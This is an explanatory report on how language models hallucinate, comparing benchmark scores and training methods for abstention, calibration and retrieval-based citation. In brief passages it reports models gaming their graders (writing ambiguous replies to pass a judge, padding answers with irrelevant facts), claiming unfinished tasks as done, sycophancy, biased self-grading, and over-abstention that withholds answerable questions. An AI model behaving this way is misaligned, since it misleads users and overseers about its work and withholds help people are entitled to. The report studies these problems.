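Mythos 5.1 improved in how accurately it reported its own inputs and work. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations per model, in which other models set up scenarios and conversed with the model under test. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than earlier Claude models to misrepresent files, tool output or what a user had written. It also claimed less often to have finished tasks it hadn't finished, and it was less sycophantic.

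These results are compatible because the investigations looked for invented inputs and unrequested deception, while the decline on MASK came from instructions to assert something false. A developer who wants an assistant to summarise documents might reasonably upgrade to Mythos 5.1, but one who needs a model that resists instructions to mislead might not.

### Different routes to a higher net score

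Artificial Analysis used the original question set until it introduced v1.1, so older and newer models have scores on the same 6,000 questions. The table compares an earlier and a later model from each of three developers. Limits such as "at most" are again inferred from a model's absence from the top three on accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
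|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | at most 60% | at most 27% | at most 68% | 33 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (high) | 44% to 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% | 44 |

The best net score in the November 2025 study was 4.8. By September 2026, the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Fable 5.1 at 43. The developers achieved this large improvement in different ways.

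Anthropic's reduction in wrong answers came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus, and the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 24%. But the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%, because Fable 5.1 guesses more often when it doesn't know an answer. The two models belong to different product lines, so this is not strictly a comparison of successive versions.

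The Opus line also improved. Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 in April 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Opus 5.5 scored 48, but on the newer questions, so the further gain of 22 points is approximate. Opus 5.5 is less accurate than Fable 5.1 but has a higher net score because it gives fewer wrong answers.

Google's improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview must have come largely from abstaining more. Artificial Analysis gave the newer model a net score of 33, twenty points above the older one. If the hallucination rate had stayed at Gemini 3 Pro's 88%, that score would have required an accuracy of about 64%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was not in the top three of a later Artificial Analysis accuracy ranking, where Claude Opus 5 took third place with 60%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in the ranking, its accuracy was at most 60%, so its hallucination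 rate had fallen by at least 20 points. A change that large between closely related versions suggests that training can make a model abstain more often without a new generation of models.

OpenAI's models improved less steadily. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 answered 59% of questions correctly on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about public figures, up from 47% for the older o1. But o3's hallucination rate also rose, from 16% to 33%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. A few months later, GPT-5 (high) still guessed often on AA-Omniscience.

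GPT-6 Astra's net score of 44 means that its accuracy is at least 44%, five points above GPT-5's. Based on the limits in the table, its hallucination rate is at least 21 points lower than GPT-5's. More reasoning apparently made little difference, since Astra scored 44 at its high effort setting and 43 at the next setting up.

### Why such comparisons are hard to interpret

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so no one outside these companies can plot their hallucination rates against parameter counts. The available evidence about model size is weak. Jackson and colleagues cite Elon Musk's claim that Grok 4 has three trillion parameters as a possible reason for its high accuracy. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis took Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as a sign that the model is very large. That may be right, but a size inferred from accuracy can't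 be evidence that size improves accuracy.

Even if the models' sizes were known, successive versions would differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. Fable 5.1 has newer training data than Claude 4.1 Opus, different post-training, and safeguards that hand some questions to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis tested it with this fallback enabled, and AA-Omniscience includes questions on health and software, so a few answers credited to Fable 5.1 may have come from the other model.

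Scores also depend on who runs the test. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on the usual scale. In the same month, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, a score of 43. Anthropic used only the public questions, about a tenth of the original set, but these don't seem to be easier. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of 0.2 points between public and private questions on v1.1.

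The fallback, the effort settings and the grading could each explain some of the gap. Anthropic graded answers as correct, incorrect or abstentions, with no category for partly correct ones. The model may also have seen some of the public questions in training, though there is no direct evidence of this. The 14-point gap is larger than most of the differences between leading models, so scores from a developer's report don't belong in the same ranking as those from Artificial Analysis.

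Anthropic ran most of the tests in its report itself and has an interest in the outcome, although it did publish the decline on MASK. Using models as judges can also bias the results. When Mythos 5.1 graded records of bad behaviour, it was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 if told that Claude had produced them. Independent tests have similar weaknesses. In the original AA-Omniscience study, Jackson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers. They acknowledge that the wording of the questions could favour GPT-5 models.

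Changes to the question set complicate comparisons over time. Most models score lower on the new questions in v1.1, but Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46. Comparing Opus 4.7's score on the old questions with Opus 5.5's on the new ones would therefore combine the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the questions.

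## Training methods that target factual reliability

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effect of training from that of size. Researchers can separate them by training copies of one open-weight model with different rewards and asking every copy the same questions. Size and pretraining data stay fixed, so any difference in errors comes from the extra training. Here, "wrong" means the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly, unless otherwise stated.

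### A reward that separates abstentions from errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the net score as a training reward. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on factual questions from the CRAG collection. Another language model checked each answer against a reference.

The training algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each question and compares every response with the group's average:

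advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of four contains one abstention and three wrong answers. The table compares TruthRL's three-valued reward with a binary one that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

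| | Binary reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the abstention | −1 | 0 |
| Reward for each wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Group mean | −1 | −0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.43 |
| Advantage of the abstention | 0 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 |

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives every response the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group, whereas the three-valued reward trains it to abstain. If the group also contains correct answers, abstention has a positive advantage only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The three-valued reward therefore favours answering when the chance of being right is above one half, as the net score does.

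Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages over all four sets when the models answered from memory. The abstentions are calculated as the remainder.

| Training | Llama 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32% / 53% / 15% | 23% / 61% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 25% / 75% / 0% | 21% / 79% / 0% |
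| R-Tuning | 20% / 34% / 47% | 10% / 11% / 79% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 37% / 63% / 0% | 29% / 71% / 1% |
| TruthRL | 31% / 21% / 49% | 19% / 13% / 69% |

Fine-tuning on reference answers made both models worse, much as Gekhman and colleagues would predict, because the models learned to produce answers they had no basis for. The researchers also tested R-Tuning, an older method of teaching abstention. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was correct, and fine-tuned the model on the result. R-Tuning reduced errors, but Llama lost more than a third of its correct answers.

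TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by 33 percentage points and its right answers by only one, so the model was fairly selective about when to abstain. It got 60% of the questions it attempted right, up from 38% before training. Qwen, however, lost nearly a fifth of its right answers. The loss is larger for both models when TruthRL is compared with the binary reward, which produced six more right answers per hundred questions for Llama and ten more for Qwen.

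Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding or penalizing abstentions when web pages were supplied with the CRAG questions. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Llama got 57% right and 19% wrong. A reward of 0.5 lowered those figures to 51% and 16%, while a penalty of 0.5 raised them to 58% and 27%. They conclude that zero is the best value, but they judged the results by net score, which counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth in a particular use.

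### Why a fixed reward can produce too much abstention

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same three-valued reward sometimes made the model abstain far too often. (Cheng Gao also led the H-Neurons study.) After training with this reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 83% of the test questions. In another run, with only 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question.

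This happens because of the group-relative advantage. Early in training, among the groups that can teach the model about abstaining, the most common kind contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions earn above-average rewards in these groups, so the model becomes more inclined to abstain on all questions, including some it could have answered. Correct answers become rarer in the samples, which leaves less evidence against abstaining. Once every response in every group is an abstention, the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero, and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

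The reward justifies some of this caution. Before training, Qwen answered 23% of these questions correctly, so abstaining was the better choice on many of them under a one-half threshold. But training with this reward lowered its accuracy to 12%, while training with the binary reward raised it to 37%. Much of the knowledge it withheld was therefore usable.

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer. For each question it samples eight responses:

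- If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
- If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

The estimate changes as the model learns because it comes from the current samples. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar with estimates made once before training, and it slightly lowered their net score.

The adaptive reward alone still made the model too cautious, so KARL uses two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect on training, so the model can improve its answers before it learns to withhold them. The other half use the adaptive reward, which keeps abstentions from disappearing. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward. A model trained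 with only the plain reward in the first stage stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

The results on NaturalQuestions, without documents, are below. The net scores are calculated from the other columns.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 |
| Llama 8B, binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 |
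| Llama 8B, fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 |
| Llama 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 |
| Qwen 7B, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −22 |
| Qwen 7B, binary reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26 |
| Qwen 7B, fixed three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 7 |
| Qwen 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2 |

For Llama, KARL is better than the fixed reward on most measures. It gives eight more right answers per hundred questions for five more wrong ones. For Qwen, it gives 14 more right answers and 19 more wrong ones, so its net score is lower than that of the model in the trap. Gao and colleagues report a clear win for KARL because they use a different measure, called Rely:

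Rely = (1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × right

On this scale, Qwen scores 51 with KARL and 26 with the fixed reward. The untrained model scores 45, although it gives almost nine times as many wrong answers as the fixed-reward model. For Qwen, the fixed reward is better if a wrong answer is considered as bad as a right answer is good, and KARL is better if the priority is getting more answers.

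KARL's extra errors come from how it defines an answerable question. If even one of eight responses is correct, perhaps by luck, abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer. If a model has probability q of answering correctly and its other seven responses all attempt an answer, then, ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the expected reward is 2q − 1 for answering and 2(1 − q)⁷ − 1 for abstaining. Answering has the higher expected reward once q exceeds about 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the fixed reward. A threshold of 0.2 might be acceptable in a quiz game, but it is too low for medical advice.

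How often a trained model abstains also depends on the training questions and on how its answers are checked. When Gao and colleagues used training questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time, it hardly learned to abstain at all and got 51% of the test questions wrong. To learn to abstain, a model needs some questions it can't answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule, Llama abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and, going by the reported scores, got none right. A rule can mark a correct answer wrong because the wording differs from the reference, which makes every attempt look risky. But a language model used as a checker can be exploited. In the KARL experiments, where a judge sorted replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, the model learned to write ambiguously, so that a reply could pass as correct if it happened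 to include the answer and as uncertain if it didn't. The researchers stopped this by first using fixed phrases to detect abstentions.

The fixed reward doesn't always lead to collapse. TruthRL kept most of Llama's right answers in Wei and colleagues' study but lost more of them in the KARL study. Wei and colleagues' models reasoned in writing before they answered, while the KARL models had to answer directly in at most 64 tokens. The two studies also trained their models on different questions. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

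### Training a model to state its confidence

A fixed reward builds one threshold into the model. OpenAI's proposal for open rubrics would let the user set a threshold t in the instructions instead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to follow such a threshold. They drew a random threshold for each question, stated it in the prompt using OpenAI's wording, and penalised errors by the matching formula.

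The model did not learn to follow the threshold given in the prompt. It abstained more as training went on, but at much the same rate at every threshold. It even declined questions when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty. The result comes from one small model, so it doesn't rule out open rubrics, but it shows that a model may need more than the right incentive to follow one.

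The researchers had more success when they asked the model to give a probability p that its answer was right. Software can then hide any answer whose probability falls below the user's threshold. The reward is:

reward = 2pv − p²

Here v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the reported confidence p equals q. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it reports 60%, but only 0.2 if it reports 100%. The highest possible average is q², so it rises as the model gets more answers right. Wu and colleagues derived the formula by averaging the penalty scheme over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

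They trained the model only on mathematics, then tested it on 100 very hard competition problems (BeyondAIME) and, without further training, on SimpleQA. The larger models in the table were only prompted to state their confidence. AUC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

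| Model | Mathematics: accuracy / AUC / calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy / AUC / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 29% / 0.72 / 0.63 | 6% / 0.56 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 40% / 0.90 / 0.18 | 6% / 0.70 / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% / 0.70 / 0.43 | 55% / 0.56 / 0.45 |
| Grok 4 | not listed | 49% / 0.66 / 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 0.71 / 0.16 | 44% / 0.84 / 0.10 |

On mathematics, the small model became better than GPT-5 at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones and about equally well calibrated, with no loss of accuracy. This is strong evidence that training can improve this skill without a larger model. It is less clear that the small model is more reliable to use. Hiding low-confidence answers improves its ratio of right to wrong answers far more than GPT-5's, which Wu and colleagues emphasise, but GPT-5 starts from a much better ratio. Averaged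 over all confidence thresholds, the published figures imply about 2.6 right answers per wrong one for GPT-5 and about 1.4 for the version of the small model they highlight.

The claim about factual questions is weaker. The small model's calibration error on SimpleQA matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Grok 4's is a third lower, although the abstract describes the small model as on a par with both. GPT-5's error is less than a quarter as large. The small model's error of 0.46 is also large in absolute terms. The model was right 6% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence was typically about 50%.

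Hiding every answer below 50% confidence would be the right decision, meaning a correct answer is shown or a wrong one hidden, on 54% of the questions. Hiding every answer would be right on 94%. Both the AUC and the calibration error improved a lot, so some of the skill clearly carried over from mathematics, but not enough for a user to rely on the confidence figures.

### Learning to abstain without labelled answers

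All these methods require the correct answer to every training question. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested whether a model's own token probabilities could substitute for those answers. They had each model answer a set of questions and averaged the log-probability of the tokens in each answer. They replaced the answers with the lowest averages with "I'm not sure" and kept the rest, right or wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting answers.

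The comparison method used the same recipe, except that it used correctness labels to determine where the model should abstain. The test had 700 questions about people and things absent from the training set. The error rates in this table cover only the questions a model answered.

| Model | Errors before | After, with labels | After, without labels | Questions answered, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
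| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% |

The two methods did about equally well. Asaria and colleagues caution that this does not prove the methods are equal, since they trained each model only once and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. When they trained the models harder on the uncertain questions instead of teaching them to abstain, errors did not fall.

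Training sharply reduced the share of questions the models answered correctly. Assuming the untrained models answered nearly every question, that share fell from about 55% to 32% for Llama 8B and from about 34% to 7% for Qwen3 4B. The paper also reports roughly seven useful abstentions for every one that withheld a correct answer, but that ratio can't apply to the results in the table, which imply about 1.6 to one for Llama 8B.

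Token probabilities also fail to reveal confident errors. At a less cautious setting, the model answered 39% of all questions incorrectly, and most of those answers had probabilities too high to indicate doubt. The method trains the model to repeat such answers by using them as targets. Simhi and colleagues found the same kind of confident mistake when they altered prompts.

### Checking answers after the model has written them

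Developers can also leave the answering model alone and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Their selector is a second version of the same model with a small set of extra weights. They trained it on 8,000 pairs of questions and candidate answers to predict whether an answer was correct. The system shows an answer only if the selector's estimate exceeds the threshold the user requested.

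The baseline was a filter that needed less compute. It prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true, then adjusted the probability to fit past results. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the filter showed answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector answered 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. As shares of all questions, right answers rose from about 16% to 26%, while wrong answers stayed at roughly 4.5%. Both methods chose from the same candidate answers, so the selector was showing correct answers that the filter withheld.

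Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain from reinforcement learning across four versions, which varied the number of responses per group, the range of thresholds in training, and whether the penalty followed the requested threshold. This is weak evidence against the method, because each run used only 504 questions and about 12,000 responses, compared with 19,200 questions and about 150,000 responses for KARL. The runs also used exact matching to grade answers, and a rule of that kind had made TruthRL abstain almost always.

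### Training for accurate long answers

A biography can contain thirty claims, some true and some false, so a single mark for right, wrong or abstaining doesn't fit it well. In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly dealt with this through preference tuning, as in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* and *FLAME*. They had a model write several answers to a prompt, estimated how much of each answer was true, and trained the model to prefer the more factual one. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) object that researchers using such methods focused on factual gains and paid little attention to how the training affected other abilities.

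Binary retrieval-augmented reward trains a model by checking its answers against web pages collected beforehand. A program finds passages relevant to an answer, and another language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer. The answer earns 1 if there are none and 0 if there is even one. The method uses the web pages only to calculate the reward, and after training the model answers from memory.

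Chen and colleagues compared this with several other training methods on Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong in long answers, and the share of short questions answered wrongly when the model was free to abstain. For general requests, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies.

| Training | Long answers: wrong claims | Short answers: wrong | AlpacaEval |
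|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference tuning | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of true claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Preference tuning helped only modestly. It uses answers collected before training, so it can't correct errors the model makes later as it changes. TruthRL's results fit this explanation. One round of tuning did not reduce Llama's errors on CRAG. Repeating it with fresh answers helped for three rounds, but the model got worse in the fourth.

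Training for general quality raised the share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. The judge that supplied the reward gave more weight to detail than to truth. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's score by only 0.1 out of 10. This supports the suspicion that ordinary post-training can encourage falsehoods by rewarding qualities other than truth.

Rewarding the share of true claims reduced errors much more, but the model learned to raise that share by adding true but irrelevant facts and replacing details with safe generalities. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. The binary reward gives no credit for padding, since adding a true sentence doesn't offset a false one.

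This method has a loophole too. A model that always answered "I don't know" would get full marks, because that answer contradicts nothing. Only a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities discourages this, similar to the one Kaplan and colleagues used against forgetting. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, it dropped mostly false claims. The number of claims in a typical biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

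The models largely kept their other skills. Across ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, the average score went from 61.6 to 62.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 58.7 to 58.2 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers had planned to stop training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, so they used the tests to help choose the final model as well as to evaluate it. The average is still reassuring, because the rule could have allowed a much larger drop.

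### The same training at several sizes

Wei and colleagues applied TruthRL to models of different sizes, so the effects of training and scale can be compared directly. The results are for CRAG with web pages supplied, and the shares of correct answers are calculated from the published net scores.

| Model | Right: before / after | Wrong: before / after | Net score: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
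| Qwen 2.5 3B | 45% / 38% | 45% / 16% | 0 / 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% / 50% | 38% / 17% | 11 / 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56% / 58% | 27% / 18% | 29 / 40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% / 49% | 45% / 22% | 2 / 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% / 57% | 44% / 19% | 5 / 37 |

Before training, the larger Qwen models made fewer errors. Afterwards, all three models were wrong on 16% to 18% of questions, despite a tenfold range in size. The smallest trained model gave fewer wrong answers than the largest untrained one. Among the trained models, the share of questions answered correctly still rose with size, from 38% to 58%.

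The trend reverses under the AA-Omniscience formula, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly. Before training, this share fell with model size, from 83% to 62%, but after training it rose with size, from 26% to 44%. As in comparisons of released models, a more accurate model is left with harder questions, so the rise doesn't mean that the larger models became less truthful. The trained 32B model has by far the best net score of the three.

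This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's tendency to give wrong answers can change independently of its size. However, it comes from one method, and the models had documents to read, so the differences in accuracy reflect reading ability as well as memory. A trained 70-billion-parameter Llama shows the same separation when compared with GPT-5, a frontier model of its time. Averaged over the four question sets, the Llama model was wrong less often than GPT-5 (21% against 28%) but also right less often (51% against 65%).

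### Results on new subjects

The gains from abstention training usually carry over to factual questions on other subjects, so developers may not have to repeat it for each one. Training Llama with KARL on search queries cut its wrong answers on biomedical questions from 44% to 10% and slightly raised its right answers, from 56% to 58%. Qwen's wrong answers on the same questions fell from 35% to 22%. On multiple-choice science questions, KARL helped Llama but made little difference to Qwen, which already got 88% right.

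Training a model to abstain is riskier on tasks that depend more on reasoning than recall. The fixed three-valued reward lowered Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, from 64% to 53%, and the model abstained on 28% of the problems. KARL limited the drop to two points. On school mathematics, R-Tuning made Llama abstain on 91% of the problems, although it had been able to solve most of the set before, whereas TruthRL slightly raised its accuracy. Fine-tuning on fixed "I don't know" answers seems to teach the model to decline anything unfamiliar, while reinforcement learning depends more on the model's actual performance.

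A confidence estimate can also become unreliable on new questions. Terven and colleagues fitted their selector's probabilities to TriviaQA, then applied the selector unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions drawn from web searches. It did better than the simple filter but still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

### Users who push back

All of these experiments use single questions or requests, and no user disputes the reply. They therefore don't show whether a model that has learned to abstain will also keep to a correct answer under pressure. The rewards don't directly encourage this, because training never continues past the first reply. A model can earn full marks on every training question and still switch from Canberra to Sydney when a user disputes its answer.

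TruthRL comes closest to testing reliability under pressure with a set of comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger. These questions encourage guessing because they name two possible answers. After training, Llama's wrong answers fell from 40% to 17%, mostly because its right answers rose from 50% to 69%. Judging from the percentages, the set probably has only about a hundred questions, and offering a choice is much milder pressure than arguing for a wrong answer.

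TruthRL and KARL also told their models to reply "invalid question" when a question rested on a false premise. Neither study reports separately how often the models did so, so their results don't show whether the training helps with false premises, one of the most common forms of pressure.

Abstention training might make a model yield more easily when a user objects. The objection might lower the model's confidence in a correct answer, and a model that abstains readily could then switch to "I'm not sure". That would be less harmful than agreeing with the user, but it would still withhold a correct answer. Researchers could test this by adding both mistaken and valid objections to the training conversations and rewarding the accuracy of the final answer.

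### Whether training adds knowledge

Most of the gains come from the model abstaining on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Chen and colleagues checked this by telling their trained model to make its best guess instead of abstaining. Its accuracy barely changed from before training, rising from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When the model was allowed to abstain, it declined to answer 55% of the PopQA questions, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 71% to 27%.

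The share of correct answers on PopQA fell by about two points when the model could abstain. For a user who would have checked every answer anyway, abstention saves time but has no other benefit to offset that drop.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at recalling facts it learned in pretraining. In the KARL experiments, the binary reward raised Llama's accuracy on biomedical questions from 56% to 66%, although the training set consisted of general search queries. The gain more plausibly came from better recall than from new biomedical facts learned from those queries. This fits the finding in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that many errors are failures of recall.

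The same reward eliminated abstentions, and 34% of the biomedical answers were wrong. KARL's two stages lost most of the extra recall but produced far fewer errors.

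## Retrieval and web search at the time of answering

Abstention training stops a model from guessing but adds few facts. Retrieval supplies facts when the user asks a question, by fetching documents or web pages for the model to read before it replies. Chen and colleagues used such pages only to score answers during training.

### Five steps and what can go wrong in each

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, use the example of a question about when the publisher of Roald Dahl's booklet on railway safety closed down. The publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated until 2001. A system with web search would typically go through five steps to find this out:

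1. Query: the system turns the question into search terms. If it searches only for the booklet, it may find the publication date, 1991, but nothing about what happened to the publisher. A false premise in the question can also end up in the search terms.
2. Fetch: software downloads the pages that the search found. Some may be wrong or out of date, and others may be in a format the model can't open.
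3. Select: the software keeps the passages that look most relevant. It might keep one stating that the Board ran most of Britain's railways until 1997 and drop the one that gives 2001.
4. Answer: the model writes a reply from the passages and its own memory. With only the first passage, it might answer "1997".
5. Cite: the model attaches a source to its claim. It can invent the source, or cite a real page that doesn't support the claim.

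Better search helps with the first three steps. In the last two, the model can still go wrong when the search has worked perfectly.

### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether models' citations support their claims. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two replies, and the conversation ends after the third. Except in programming, the prompt requires a citation for each factual claim.

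A program then checks the claims:

1. A model extracts individual claims that have a citation.
2. The program searches the web up to five times per claim and downloads the full text of likely sources, including PDFs.
3. It selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. A judge model decides whether the reference exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

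To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged 100 conversations in each of these three subjects and at most five claims per reply. In programming, they judged whole replies from all 200 conversations. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained code to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

The table shows hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search. GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering in both cases.

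| Subject | GPT-5.2: no search / search | Claude Opus 4.5: no search / search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% / 35.6% | 44.8% / 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% / 52.6% | 84.0% / 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% / 48.8% | 85.6% / 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% / 15.8% | 25.7% / 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% / 38.2% | 60.0% / 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate. That is a bigger improvement than going from the smallest GPT-5 model to the standard one, which lowered the rate without search from 85% to 72%. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Claude did slightly worse in programming, though differences this small could be due to chance. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 much more in law, lowering its rate from 46.4% to 33.5% without search.

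These rates differ from the share of statements that are false. In law, for example, the judge must reject a claim that its source only partly supports and a citation with any wrong detail, such as the year, so a true claim with a wrong page number counts as a hallucination. The rates also exclude claims without a citation. The judge seems fairly reliable. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

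### Invented references and real ones that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the total gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them.

| Model | Invented or incorrect reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
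| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers. GPT-5.2 improved in almost no other way, because nearly half its claims still cited a real paper that did not support them. Claude made this kind of error half as often with search.

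A claim that its cited source doesn't support is harder for a reader to spot than an invented reference. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may then have a paper's title and abstract but have to guess the details. Claude cited encyclopaedic pages more often and research papers less often than GPT-5.2 did. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from citing sources it could open, which is sensible but less helpful to a user who wants the original research.

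### Errors that carry over between replies

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose during the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since the input for each reply includes the whole conversation so far. They counted how many incorrect references from each model's first replies to the research questions reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or 20%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. The other five models had rates between these two or just below Claude's.

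These figures show that some errors persist, but repeated errors probably can't explain the whole rise, because at least four out of five incorrect references did not reappear. The questions also changed. In law, the model playing the user had instructions to ask "specific and focused" follow-ups, which may need more obscure sources than the opening question. In programming, the follow-ups narrowed the task to something easier, such as fixing one function, and the hallucination rate fell. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the references in the earlier replies and then asking the same follow-up question.

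The simulated user in HalluHard is curious and never disputes an answer, so the benchmark does not show whether having a source in its context helps a model maintain a correct answer when a user objects.

### Passages that lack the answer

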